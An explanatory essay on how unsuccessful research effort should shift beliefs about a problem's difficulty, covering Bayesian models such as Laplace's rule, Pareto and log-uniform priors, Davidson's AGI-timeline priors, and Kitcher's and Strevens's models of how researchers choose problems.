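# How observed research effort on a problem should change beliefs about its difficulty

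## What do difficulty and effort mean for an unsolved problem?

To estimate how hard an unsolved problem is, people often start with how much work has failed to solve it. Hard problems take more work to solve than easy ones, so a failure should make us more confident that the problem is hard. How much more confident depends on what "hard" means and what counts as work.

Two problems have each been open for fifty years. Thousands of people have tried to solve one of them, and almost nobody has tried the other. Which is probably harder?

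Both kinds exist. P versus NP, the question whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, is a heavily attacked problem: on its fiftieth anniversary MIT Technology Review, in *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), described "Herculean attempts" by researchers around the world. Neglected problems are harder to name, for obvious reasons, but the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of questions and some of them drew hardly any attention. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that many of the Erdős problems that AI systems have solved were obscure ones. Mathematicians had forgotten them until a website made them popular, and the solutions turned out to be straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. So a problem can stay open for decades and still be fairly easy. (How many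 neglected problems are easy is another matter, since the easy ones are the ones that fall when somebody finally looks.)

If two problems are unsolved, it is reasonable to conclude that the one more people have worked on is harder, provided that the two looked equally hard at the start and that those people's work could have succeeded. To say how strong this inference is, we need to define difficulty and effort.

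### Difficulty as a threshold and as a rate

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, gave the simplest definition of difficulty, which is the critical amount of resources, D, needed to solve a problem. No part of the problem is solved until total effort reaches D, when all of it is solved at once. If effort is measured in person-years (one person working full time for a year), a problem with D = 300 is solved when the three-hundredth person-year is complete, whoever does the work. Cotton-Barratt had in mind questions that somebody needs to answer only once, such as how to build an economical fusion reactor. Proofreading a long book is a different sort of task, because anyone who has proofread a few pages can estimate how much work remains.

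On this definition, the problem has a definite D that nobody knows in advance, so all the uncertainty is in the observer's beliefs. If researchers have spent 100 person-years without finding a solution, and would have recognised one, the observer can rule out every value of D up to 100.

Cotton-Barratt concedes that the definition ignores luck and treats all resources as alike, though he thinks neither simplification would change the expected results much. The definition also ignores partial progress and assumes that the problem has a solution. A reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long he expected to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. He agreed that he should have stated the assumption that a solution exists, and suggested using the model only to estimate the chance of success if success is possible.

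The other definition makes success partly random. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who divides effort among several approaches, each either valid or flawed. A valid approach produces a breakthrough at a constant rate λ, which is high if the problem is easy and low if it is hard. This success rate, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance of solving the problem per unit of further effort, given that it is still unsolved. Difficulty is then 1/λ, the average effort a solution takes.

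The survival probability is the chance that a problem of a given difficulty is still unsolved after a given amount of effort. With a constant success rate λ, the survival probability after effort E is e^(−λE). A problem with a success rate of 0.01 per person-year has a difficulty of 100 person-years, but it has roughly a 10% chance of being solved within the first 10 person-years and a 37% chance of still being unsolved after 100. With a fixed threshold D, the survival probability is 1 until effort reaches D and 0 from then on.

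A constant rate of success allows for luck but ignores accumulated progress. It makes the thousandth person-year as promising as the first, even though earlier researchers usually leave behind tools and partial results. It also implies some chance of success at every moment, which can be clearly false. As Cotton-Barratt remarks about a related model, we can tell that spending another $100 on fusion today will not produce a working reactor today, even without knowing how hard fusion is.

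Impossible problems fit a little better when difficulty is defined by a success rate than when it is defined by a threshold. Their success rate is zero, which Wu's model permits for the hard case, so their difficulty is infinite. But anyone using the model must still estimate the probability that a problem is impossible, and that probability may not be small. *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open mathematical problems that Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, uses to test AI systems. Epoch AI excluded problems that mathematicians generally believe have no solution, but still estimated, from what it called very rough guesses, that between 10% and 40% of the remaining problems were not solvable as posed.

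### Four ways to count effort

The crudest measure of effort is the number of calendar years a problem has been open. *Is MATH Ready for P=NP?* (2021), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, lists the youth of P versus NP among the possible reasons for the lack of progress, calling fifty years "a drop in the mathematical bucket". It then counters that fifty years of modern mathematics is a lot. Both remarks are fair, because this measure counts a year the same whether ten people or ten thousand are working on mathematics.

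Hisano and Sornette (2012) had this trouble with real data in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. They could not reject a constant rate of 0.01 proofs per conjecture per year, which means an average wait of a century. At that rate, each of the two problems at the beginning had about a 61% chance of staying open for fifty years, however many people worked on it. They warn that growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true distribution.

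The number of people working on a problem now measures the current rate of effort, which can be high even if nobody had heard of the problem last year. The models of difficulty instead require cumulative effort, the total person-years spent on the problem so far.

Cumulative effort is hard to observe, and a problem's fame is a poor proxy for it. One problem in Epoch AI's collection asks for a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23. According to the survey answers in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois*, about 100 mathematicians knew the problem well, but only 5 to 10 had made a serious attempt on it. Counting everyone who knew the problem well would therefore overstate the number who seriously attempted it at least tenfold. For the first 14 problems in the collection, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* gives estimates of how many mathematicians have made a serious attempt, ranging from 2–4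 to 50–100.

Even an exact count of person-years can mislead. The same blog post quotes the computer scientist Harry Lewis on the alchemists, who thought they were making progress on turning lead into gold but were not, although the problem was solvable. Lewis's other example is jumping off higher and higher buildings as a route to powered flight. Effective effort is cumulative effort discounted for work on approaches that could not have succeeded, and for duplication. If fifty people separately try the same standard method and it fails for the same reason each time, together they have tested about as much as one of them would have alone.

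The figures in this table are invented, and they show how far the four measures can come apart.

| Problem | Calendar years open | People at work now | Cumulative effort (person-years) | Effective effort (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded conjecture | 50 | 200 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Neglected conjecture | 50 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| New fashion | 2 | 500 | 600 | 200 |
| Alchemists' quest | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |

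The alchemists' quest ranks highest in calendar years and cumulative effort, but lowest in effective effort. The new fashion has the most people and the fewest years. P versus NP's rank in effective effort is debatable. *Is MATH Ready for P=NP?* says that ruling out certain techniques may count as progress, but that very few people are working on techniques that might succeed.

### What a failure does to the odds

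Suppose an observer thinks a problem is either easy or hard, with a prior probability (the probability before considering the evidence) of 0.5 for each. An easy problem has a 0.2 probability of remaining unsolved after 100 person-years of work, and a hard one has a 0.8 probability. The observer then learns that researchers have put 100 person-years into the problem without solving it.

If there are 200 such problems, 100 easy and 100 hard, about 20 easy ones and 80 hard ones remain unsolved after 100 person-years of work on each. The observer's posterior probability (the probability after accounting for the evidence) that a remaining problem is hard is therefore 80%.

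The same calculation is quicker in odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is under one hypothesis as under the other, here 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1 by 4 gives posterior odds of 4 to 1. An observer who started at 10% for "hard", or odds of 1 to 9, would arrive at 4 to 9, about 31%. The failure multiplies both observers' odds by 4, but they still disagree afterwards because they started with different priors.

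The failure also lowers the forecast. Before the work began, the chance of a solution within 100 person-years was 50%. If the success rates are constant, the chance within the next 100 is now 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. The chance fell because the observer learned that the problem is probably the hard one, not because the problem became harder.

If the rate of solution is constant, survival probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 correspond to difficulties of about 62 and 448 person-years, and each further 100 person-years of failure multiplies the odds that the problem is hard by 4. If difficulty is a threshold, 0.2 means that a fifth of the problems in the "easy" class require more than 100 person-years. The effect of a second 100 person-years of failure then depends on how the thresholds are spread within each class, and for most real problems the spread may cover many orders of magnitude.

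This is enough to answer the question about the two fifty-year-old problems, at least with the invented figures. If both start at even odds of being hard and the rates stay constant, the crowded conjecture, which has gone unsolved through 500 person-years of effective effort, has its odds of being hard multiplied by 4 five times, to 1,024 to 1. The neglected problem has had only 3 person-years of effective effort, which raises its probability of being hard from 50% to 51%, so we have learned little about its difficulty. But if only 10 of the crowd's 4,000 person-years went to approaches that could have worked, the crowded conjecture's probability of being hard is 53%, close to the neglected problem's.

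Real figures are seldom good enough for this calculation. For the M23 polynomial, the person who assessed the problem guessed that an expert would need 3 to 12 months. Epoch AI defines such guesses as the amount of full-time work that would give the most capable mathematician an even chance of solving the problem. Suppose five people had each worked on it full-time for six months. If 12 months of work gave an even chance, the probability that the problem would remain unsolved after those 2.5 person-years would be about 18%; if 3 months did, it would be about 0.1%. The problem did remain unsolved after the serious attempts, whatever their length, until a group of mathematicians working with AI solved it and Epoch AI marked it as solved in August 2026. The problem may have been harder than the guess, the attempts may have been shorter than six months, or the people who made them may not have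 been the ones best placed to succeed. Mathematicians who supplied guesses for the collection also warned that such guesses might be no better than noise.

### What the calculation takes for granted

To justify moving from even odds to 80%, the observer also needs to know whether anyone would have recognised a success, what the researchers tried, and why they spent the effort.

Even in mathematics, a correct solution can go unrecognized. Epoch AI uses purpose-built programs to check proposed answers to its open problems, and in July 2026 it withdrew two problems because their programs would not have detected correct solutions reliably enough. An AI system could have solved either problem and been recorded as failing. If correct solutions go unnoticed half the time, the chance of seeing no success in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.6 for an easy problem and from 0.8 to 0.9 for a hard one.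 The likelihood ratio then drops from 4 to 1.5, and the posterior probability that the problem is hard drops from 80% to 60%.

The numbers are the same if everyone would have recognised a solution but all 100 person-years went into one approach with an even chance of being flawed. Wu builds his model around this ambiguity, in which a solver who has failed cannot tell whether the idea was bad or the problem is hard.

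The reasons researchers worked on a problem also affect the odds that it is hard. Researchers choose problems partly by how solvable they look, so their willingness to put 100 person-years into this one may itself be evidence that it is easy. If easy problems are four times as likely as hard ones to attract that much work, even odds of "hard" had already dropped to 1 to 4 when the work began, and the failure only brings them back to even.

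## How much harder should a problem look after effort on it has failed?

Suppose everyone knows that a problem's success rate is 0.01 per person-year. Before anyone starts, the chance of solving it within 100 person-years is 63%. If those 100 person-years fail, the chance for the next 100 is still 63%, and the same is true after 1,000 person-years of failure. The failures were bad luck, and nobody learns anything about the difficulty from them because everyone already knew the success rate. Similarly, Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the time a radioactive particle has left does not depend on how long it has lasted.

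At a solution rate of 0.01 per person-year, 1,000 person-years of failure has about one chance in 22,000 of happening. In practice, most people who saw that much failure would decide that the rate had never been 0.01, which means they were not certain of it. People learn about difficulty from failure only when they have this kind of uncertainty. The same is true of a fixed threshold. If everyone knows that a problem needs exactly 300 person-years, the first 100 bring the solution closer but leave the difficulty at 300.

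An observer who is unsure how hard a problem is spreads belief over many possible success rates. After effort E has failed, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each rate λ by the probability of failure at that rate, e^(−λE), so high rates lose the largest share of their weight. Ord uses this to explain the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. His examples are mostly lifespans, but the same mathematics applies to failed effort on a problem.

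How far beliefs should move depends on how the observer spread them at the start.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace wanted to calculate the probability that a run of one result, such as the sun rising every morning, would end on the next trial. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown probability p of ending the run, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely before the first trial. In research, a trial is some unit of effort and the run is a series of failures.

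If p is the true value, n trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, this comes to 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, n + m trials all fail with probability 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the probability that the next m trials fail once n have failed:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With m = 1, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. With m = n + 1, the formula gives one half, so after 50 failed trials there is an even chance that the next 51 will all fail too.

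Laplace's rule is too optimistic about most hard problems because it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that the rule would have put the chance of nuclear war at 50% in 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons. The bias shrinks as failures accumulate but does not vanish.

The answer also depends on what counts as one trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They have the same evidence but get different answers because a flat prior on the chance of an earthquake per decade is a different belief from a flat prior on the chance per year. Research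 has no natural unit for a trial, which could be a person-year, a paper or a morning's thought.

### An unknown success rate

Treating effort as continuous removes the need to choose what counts as one trial. Suppose the observer's prior for the success rate λ is a gamma distribution, with density proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) for positive λ. Here a controls how concentrated the belief is, b is an amount of effort, and the expected rate is a/b.

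After effort E has failed, multiplying the prior by e^(−λE) gives λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+E)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with b + E in place of b, so the expected success rate has fallen from a/b to a/(b + E). In effect, b is an amount of failure that the observer had already imagined before the work began. Averaging e^(−λx) over the new distribution gives the chance that a further x person-years also fail:

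((b + E)/(b + E + x))^a

The chance of a long wait now falls as a power of effort, much more slowly than it would at a known rate, where the fall is exponential. Distributions with this kind of tail belong to the Pareto family.

If a = 1 and b = 100, the expected success rate starts at 1 in 100 per person-year, drops to 1 in 200 after 100 person-years of failure and reaches 1 in 1,100 after 1,000. Over those 1,000 person-years, the further effort needed for an even chance of success grows from 100 person-years to 1,100. An observer with a = 0.5 and b = 50 starts at the same expected rate but is less sure of it, so the same 1,000 person-years of failure lower it further, to 1 in 2,100.

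With a = 1 and b = 0, the formula becomes E/(E + x), which Sevilla and Erdil recommend for events that have never happened. They warn that this rule includes an imaginary success and so gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait. Without the imaginary success, their starting prior, proportional to 1/λ, puts so much weight on tiny rates that the formula gives a 100% chance of failing forever. They call that result absurd and replace it. I would not read much into either number on its own, because the evidence is identical and the difference comes entirely from how much weight the prior puts on rates near zero.

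A minimum success rate has the opposite effect. Ord shows that if the observer is certain the rate exceeds some minimum, the power law eventually gives way to an exponential. Suppose the minimum is 1 in 10,000 per person-year. After far more than 10,000 person-years of failed effort, the observer is almost sure that the rate is close to the minimum, and further failure barely changes the estimate.

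Ord's treatment also helps with the complaint that constant rates ignore accumulated progress. He lets the rate grow as a power of time, with its overall scale unknown. If the success rate grows in proportion to the effort already spent, the further effort needed for an even chance of success is about 41% of past effort in the long run. With a constant rate and the same flat prior on the scale, it is 100%. So the problem still looks harder after each failure, but by less than with a constant rate. This effect disappears only when the rate grows exponentially or faster.

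Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, used a Pareto distribution to forecast when researchers would have a clear idea of how much more progress was needed to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. They compared this milestone to a plane starting to taxi rather than taking off, and did not forecast when AGI itself would arrive. One of their arguments for the Pareto distribution was Laplace's rule with an unknown rate. Another was that, by dimensional analysis, someone who does not know the scale of the answer should not have beliefs that change with the units.

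The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New Paper* quotes the paper's conclusion that such a distribution favours short-term strategies more than a less skewed one with the same median. With a = 1 and b = 0, fifty years of failure imply a median wait of another fifty years and a 17% chance of success in the next ten. A normal distribution for the remaining wait, centred on fifty years with a standard deviation of fifteen, gives a chance below 1% over the same ten years.

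### An unknown order of magnitude

Cotton-Barratt's threshold model for the Global Priorities Project assumes that the observer does not know even the order of magnitude of a problem's difficulty. He suggests a rough test for this ignorance: no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the observer's belief. Such a belief is a wide, fairly smooth curve on a logarithmic scale, and he approximates it with a log-uniform prior. This prior gives equal probability to each doubling of difficulty between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. He concedes that the true curve is never flat, but thinks the approximation is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of 2 over the central range.

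The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is the fraction of the box that z has covered:

ln(z/x)/ln(y/x)

If z person-years of work have failed to solve the problem, the observer rules out every difficulty below z and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The chance of success in the next person-year is then about 1/(z ln(y/z)).

Suppose a problem's difficulty is log-uniform from 10 to 1,000,000 person-years. This range has five tenfold steps, each with a 20% chance of containing the true difficulty. The median is about 3,200 person-years, halfway along the logarithmic scale. Researchers then spend 1,000 person-years and fail. Their work covered the first two steps, so it had a 40% chance of success. Each of the remaining three steps now has a one-third chance, and the median is about 31,600 person-years.

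After the failure, the problem's estimated median difficulty is ten times higher, but the mean is only 1.7 times higher, rising from about 87,000 to 145,000 person-years. The mean rises less because it depends mostly on the most difficult cases, which the failure did not rule out.

At the start, any given doubling of effort had a 6% chance of containing the solution. The doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 person-years now has a 10% chance, because probability has shifted from easier values to harder ones. But that doubling takes another 1,000 person-years of work, and the chance of success in the next single person-year is now 0.014%, about sixty times lower than the 0.87% when 10 had been spent.

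A Pareto model with a = 1 and b = 0 gives that same doubling a 50% chance. An argument by Richard Gott, which Ord sets out, helps explain this large gap. Gott also starts with a log-uniform prior, though an unbounded one, and rules out every value below the present age. He then weights each remaining total lifespan T by 1/T, because a longer life has more moments at which someone might have looked. This weighting produces the Pareto distribution with a 50% chance at each doubling. Someone who has followed a problem since work began did not arrive at a random moment, so they have no reason to apply the weighting. To match the log-uniform model's chance for the next person-year, the Pareto exponent would have to be about 0.14 instead of 1.

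### Problems that may be impossible

So far we have assumed that every problem has a solution. Now suppose the observer gives a 20% prior probability to the problem being impossible, and keeps the same log-uniform prior for the case where it is possible.

Out of 100 such problems, 20 are impossible and 80 are possible. After 1,000 person-years on each, researchers have solved 32 of the 80 possible ones (40%). That leaves 68 unsolved, 20 of them impossible, so the probability that a remaining problem is impossible rises from 20% to 29%. The chance of solving a remaining problem in the next doubling of effort is 7%.

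| Failed effort (person-years) | Median difficulty if possible | Next doubling succeeds, if possible | Probability of impossibility | Next doubling succeeds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,200 | 6% | 20% | 5% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 8% | 24% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 10% | 29% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 15% | 38% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 316,000 | 30% | 56% | 13% |

The probability that the problem is impossible rises slowly because failure was never very surprising. Even if the problem was solvable, the first 1,000 person-years had a 60% chance of failing. The last rows depend heavily on the upper bound of 1,000,000, which makes the observer certain that a solvable problem will be solved by then. The 30% and 56% are therefore less reliable for anyone who is unsure of the bound.

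A reader of Cotton-Barratt's post described an engineer who thinks there is a 25% chance that a bridge can meet a strict specification, and who expects to drop below 10% after working for a certain time without success. Going from 25% to 10% changes the odds from 1:3 to 1:9. To justify that change, the attempt must have had a two-thirds chance of finding a design if one existed, which is more than a quick look would have.

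Cotton-Barratt's simpler, practical advice is to estimate the probability that the problem can be solved, given what is known today, and multiply the value of the work by that probability.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) develops the most thorough version of this kind of update, to forecast AGI. He starts with Laplace's rule. The field is generally held to have begun in 1956, so 64 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2020. The rule therefore gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. He rejects this result because the same rule would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving in the field's first ten years.

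His replacement has four inputs. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast failure lowers that chance. The other two inputs are the date from which failures count and the definition of a trial. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(N + n/v)

This is the gamma model's a/(b + E), with v for a and N for b/a. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates the effect of v with an observer who starts at 1 in 100 and sees 100 failures. With v at one virtual success, the chance falls to 1 in 200, and with v at ten it falls only to 1 in 110. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With v at 0.1, fifty failed years would take the observer from 1 in 100 to 1 in 600, which seems far too large a drop when fifty failures were fairly likely anyway.

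The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson estimated it from how long other ambitious technologies and some mathematical conjectures had taken, and chose a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 per year, with a central value of 1 in 300. Starting from 1 in 300, 64 failed years lower the yearly chance to 1 in 364, a drop of less than a fifth. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 64 years without it. Davidson concludes that the failure so far was weak evidence against AGI in the following decades, and that anyone who thought it very unlikely must have relied mostly on a view of its difficulty they could have held in 1956.

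An early start date changes less than one might think, because very little relevant work was done in each year of antiquity. Counting every year equally from 5000 BC gives nearly 7,000 failed years. Davidson instead weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, and gets between 139 and 220 trials before 1956.

He then runs the update on researchers and computing power, defining a trial as a 1% increase in either the total researcher-years so far or the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. He uses percentages because his uncertainty covers many orders of magnitude, which is also why Cotton-Barratt used a logarithmic scale. If cumulative researcher-years grow at a constant exponential rate, each calendar year contains the same number of trials.

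To keep the versions comparable, he sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical 4.3% a year gets the same forecast as it would from calendar years. His preferred estimate of AI's actual growth was about 11%, which puts about two and a half times as many trials in each year. That meant more past failures but also more future attempts, and the central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. Trials based on computation gave about 15%. He based these forecasts only on the absence of AGI by the end of 2020 and projections of effort from that time, and deliberately left out how capable AI systems were. The forecasts are now out of date, but the method can still be used on any problem if someone can estimate the four inputs.

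Davidson also tried a 20% prior that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, the 64 failures raised the probability of impossibility to 29%. This matches the worked example above because in both cases there was about a 60% chance of seeing only failures if success was possible. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000, the probability of impossibility rose only to 21%, and with 1 in 10 it rose to 67%. Davidson takes the last figure as a strong reason not to use a first-trial probability as high as 1 in 10.

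A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objected that independent trials with a constant chance of success might describe a short stretch of work, such as Edison's attempts, but not the whole history of trying to make something. That seems right as a description of research. Davidson defends the model by arguing that its forecasts depend mainly on the inputs. He simulated another model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and set it to give the same chance of success in the first hundred years as the independent-trials model. Its annual chances of success were much lower at first, but after about fifty years the two models agreed to within a factor of 2. They agree only if the observer has no idea how many steps remain.

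### How much can problems differ?

If failure changes the chance that the next doubling succeeds so little, perhaps that chance also varies little between problems. Thomas Kwa made this argument in 2022, and *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) recommends it as further reading. Kwa defines a problem's tractability as the fraction of it that a doubling of resources would solve in expectation. If 10% is ordinary, one doubling would be certain to solve a problem ten times more tractable, and few such problems remain unsolved. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten more doublings, about a thousand times the resources, for roughly a 10% chance of success. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are more tractable than that, so the tractability of most of them lies within a hundredfold range.

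The argument depends on logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of effort is worth about as much as the last. The log-uniform model has such returns, so we can use it to check the lower end of Kwa's range. For the next doubling to have only a 1% chance of success after 1,000 failed person-years, the plausible difficulties would have to extend thirty orders of magnitude above 1,000. Hardly anyone believes that about a problem they think is solvable. But they might well believe a problem is 95% likely to be impossible, which would reduce a 10% chance to 0.5%. Kwa makes exceptions for problems that may be unsolvable in theory and for those, like teleportation, that nobody has any idea how to attack. I suspect the second exception covers many interesting problems. A student who has spent 100 hours on a question and run out of methods can reasonably give the next 100 hours less than a 1% chance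 of success, even if the question has an answer.

Even when problems differ little in tractability, a person-year can achieve far more on one than on another. If doubling the total effort has a 10% chance of solving either a problem that has received 3 person-years of work or one that has received 500, then 3 more person-years on the neglected problem give the same chance of success as 500 more on the crowded one.

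finm uses the log-uniform model for a different purpose, to warn against replacing the whole spread of difficulties with one best guess. Suppose that, after the 1,000 failures in the worked example, an organisation takes the median of 31,600 person-years as the problem's difficulty. It expects everyone else to bring total effort to 30,000, and it can add 5,000. With the point estimate, its contribution is certain to make the difference. With the full distribution, the chance that the difficulty lies between 30,000 and 35,000 is about 2%.

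Cotton-Barratt replied that using a point estimate can also lead an organisation to undervalue its work. If everyone else will stop at 5,000 person-years and the organisation can bring the total to 10,000, its work is worthless under the point estimate but has a 10% chance of being decisive under the log-uniform model.

### Known minimums and visible progress

These arguments weaken when people know something about what the work requires. Cotton-Barratt considers a task that combines 1,000 units of predictable work with a part of unknown difficulty. If the units are person-years and the unknown part is log-uniform from 10 to 1,000,000, the median total difficulty is about 4,200 person-years. Nobody could succeed within the first 1,000 person-years, so failure during that period is no evidence about difficulty, and the median stays the same. Under the simple model, the same failure would raise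 the median to about 31,600. The next 1,000 person-years have a 40% chance of success, compared with 10% under the simple model.

Kwa's range doesn't hold here either, because a doubling of effort that ends short of the minimum has no chance of success, while the doubling that passes it may have a very good chance. Point estimates work better. When nearly all of the work is predictable, as with a railway, people know the total to within a factor of 2 or 3, so planning around a single figure does little harm.

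Suppose instead that the original problem, the one with no fixed part, has a known maximum difficulty because a slow but reliable method would solve it in 100,000 person-years. After the first 1,000 person-years fail, the median still rises to 31,600, and the next doubling of effort still has a 10% chance of success. But the problem is certain to be solvable, and there is now a one-third chance that no faster method exists.

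Partial progress can change the estimate even more, in either direction. Suppose a problem has ten steps of similar difficulty and researchers finished four of them in the 1,000 failed person-years. At 250 person-years a step, the total should be around 2,500, far below 31,600. If instead three independent parts remain and each has a 10% chance of being solved in the next doubling of effort, the chance of solving all three in that doubling is 0.1%, well below Kwa's range. Both calculations require knowing how hard the remaining parts are compared with the finished ones. Cotton-Barratt warns that a single sub-question may account for essentially all of the difficulty, in which case solving nine steps out of ten is weak evidence that the tenth is close to being solved.

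## Does a crowd of researchers mean that a problem is hard or that it looks solvable?

The calculations so far have mostly ignored that researchers choose problems partly by how solvable they look. When two hundred people are working on an unsolved problem, they may have chosen it because it looked promising, but their failure to solve it so far suggests that it is hard.

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a problem is hard or tractable. Researchers can judge solvability to some extent, so a crowd forms on 80% of tractable problems and 40% of hard ones. A problem that a crowd has worked on remains unsolved with probability 0.3 if it is tractable and 0.9 if it is hard. Neglected problems get so little work that these probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.99.

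Suppose researchers crowd onto 80 of 100 tractable problems and 40 of 100 hard ones. They fail to solve 24 of those tractable problems and 36 of those hard ones, so a crowded, unsolved problem has a 60% chance of being hard. Of the 20 tractable and 60 hard problems they neglect, about 18 tractable and 59 hard ones remain unsolved. A neglected, unsolved problem therefore has a 77% chance of being hard, even though few researchers have tried to solve it.

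Nearly all of the rise to 77% comes from people staying away. Knowing only that no crowd had formed would already put the probability of "hard" at 75%. For the crowded problem, the crowd's arrival lowers that probability from 50% to 33%, and the crowd's failure then raises it to 60%.

Now suppose researchers follow fashion, so a crowd is as likely to form on a hard problem as on a tractable one. The crowd's arrival is then no longer evidence about the problem's difficulty, but its failure to solve the problem still is. The crowded problem has a 75% chance of being hard and the neglected one 52%, which reverses the earlier order.

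| Why crowds form | Crowded problem is hard | Neglected problem is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can judge solvability | 60% | 77% |
| Fashion alone | 75% | 52% |
| Observer gives even odds to judgement and fashion | 68% | 65% |
| Researchers prefer hard problems | 86% | 27% |

The third row is for the case where fashion draws a crowd to 60% of both hard and tractable problems. In the last row, crowds form on 80% of hard problems and 40% of tractable ones, which could happen if solving a notoriously difficult problem brings more prestige.

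The neglected problem looks harder only if researchers are fairly good at judging which problems are tractable. If crowds form on 80% of tractable problems, the order reverses once they also form on more than about 59% of hard ones. Further failure can also reverse it, because the decision to enter counts as evidence only once, while failures keep adding up. If success rates are constant and the crowd in the first row puts in as much work again without success, the probability that the crowded problem is hard rises to 82%. For the neglected problem, it rises to only 78% after another equally quiet period.

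### What researchers compete for

Expected solvability is only one reason to take up a problem. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) adds grants, prizes, prestige and what scientists learn from one another. Philosophers of science have modeled how such rewards spread people across lines of research, and these models help show what the number of researchers on a problem indicates about it.

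In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Each method has intrinsic prospects, meaning its chance of success if any number of people could work on it. Kitcher assumes that the number of chemists is fixed, that they know the chances of success, that they would recognise a correct answer and that at most one method will work.

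If each chemist picks the method with the better prospects, they all choose the same one. Ninety chemists would all use crystallography even if its prospects were 0.31 and model-building's were 0.30. An observer who sees a 90-to-0 split can infer which method the chemists think is better, but not how much better they think it is.

The split between methods is more informative when the chemists are ambitious. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist on the crowded method then has a reason to switch. Kitcher shows that if extra workers improve a method's chances quickly, the number of chemists on each method settles roughly in proportion to its prospects. With prospects of 0.6 and 0.3, about sixty of the ninety chemists use the first method and thirty the second, and each has about a 1% chance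 of the prize. An observer could then infer the methods' relative prospects from how many chemists use each.

This fails when a method needs a critical mass of researchers. Suppose ninety chemists are all working on the first of two methods. Each method needs 18 chemists to reach its full prospects, and the first few add little. By Kitcher's formula for this case, each chemist has a 0.67% chance of winning the prize by staying but only 0.27% by switching alone. So nobody switches, although a 60–30 split would give everyone about a 1% chance. If three chemists switched together, each would have a 0.74% chance, which is why Kitcher thinks laboratory heads who can move a whole group may help. To an outsider, the empty method looks hopeless, even though its prospects are half as good as the crowded one's.

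Michael Strevens builds on this work in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule gives the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, however close the others were. Strevens explains it as a way to allocate resources among research programmes for the greatest benefit to society. If researchers respond to the rule as he thinks, someone who joins a crowded race must expect either a good chance of success or a prize large enough to make a poor chance worthwhile.

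Critics have questioned whether the rule works this well. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that the way news of discoveries spreads through a community undermines Strevens's interpretation. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that his defence relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that the rule discourages people from checking. A problem may therefore have nobody working on it because someone has already claimed credit for solving it, perhaps wrongly.

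Kitcher's chemists all compete for one prize, but different problems carry different prizes. By the same reasoning, the number of researchers on a problem should be proportional to its prospects multiplied by the size of its prize. If one problem has twice as many researchers as another, it could have twice the prospects, or the same prospects and twice the prize.

A crowd of researchers trying to cure a common cancer is weak evidence that a cure is achievable, because a cure would be so valuable that people will work on it despite poor odds. They have less reason to accept poor odds on an unimportant puzzle, so a crowd working on one is better evidence that it looks solvable.

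When researchers neglect a problem despite a large reward for solving it, it's reasonable to conclude that they see almost no chance of success with the methods they have. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at AT&T's Bell Labs, remarked that nobody there had worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. Solving any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, but nobody had an attack, meaning a plausible way to begin.

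Researchers can still be wrong about that. Kitcher describes how geophysicists in the 1920s and 1930s seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents. Most geologists rejected continental drift, and only a few, notably Alexander du Toit, continued to develop the theory. It turned out to be broadly right.

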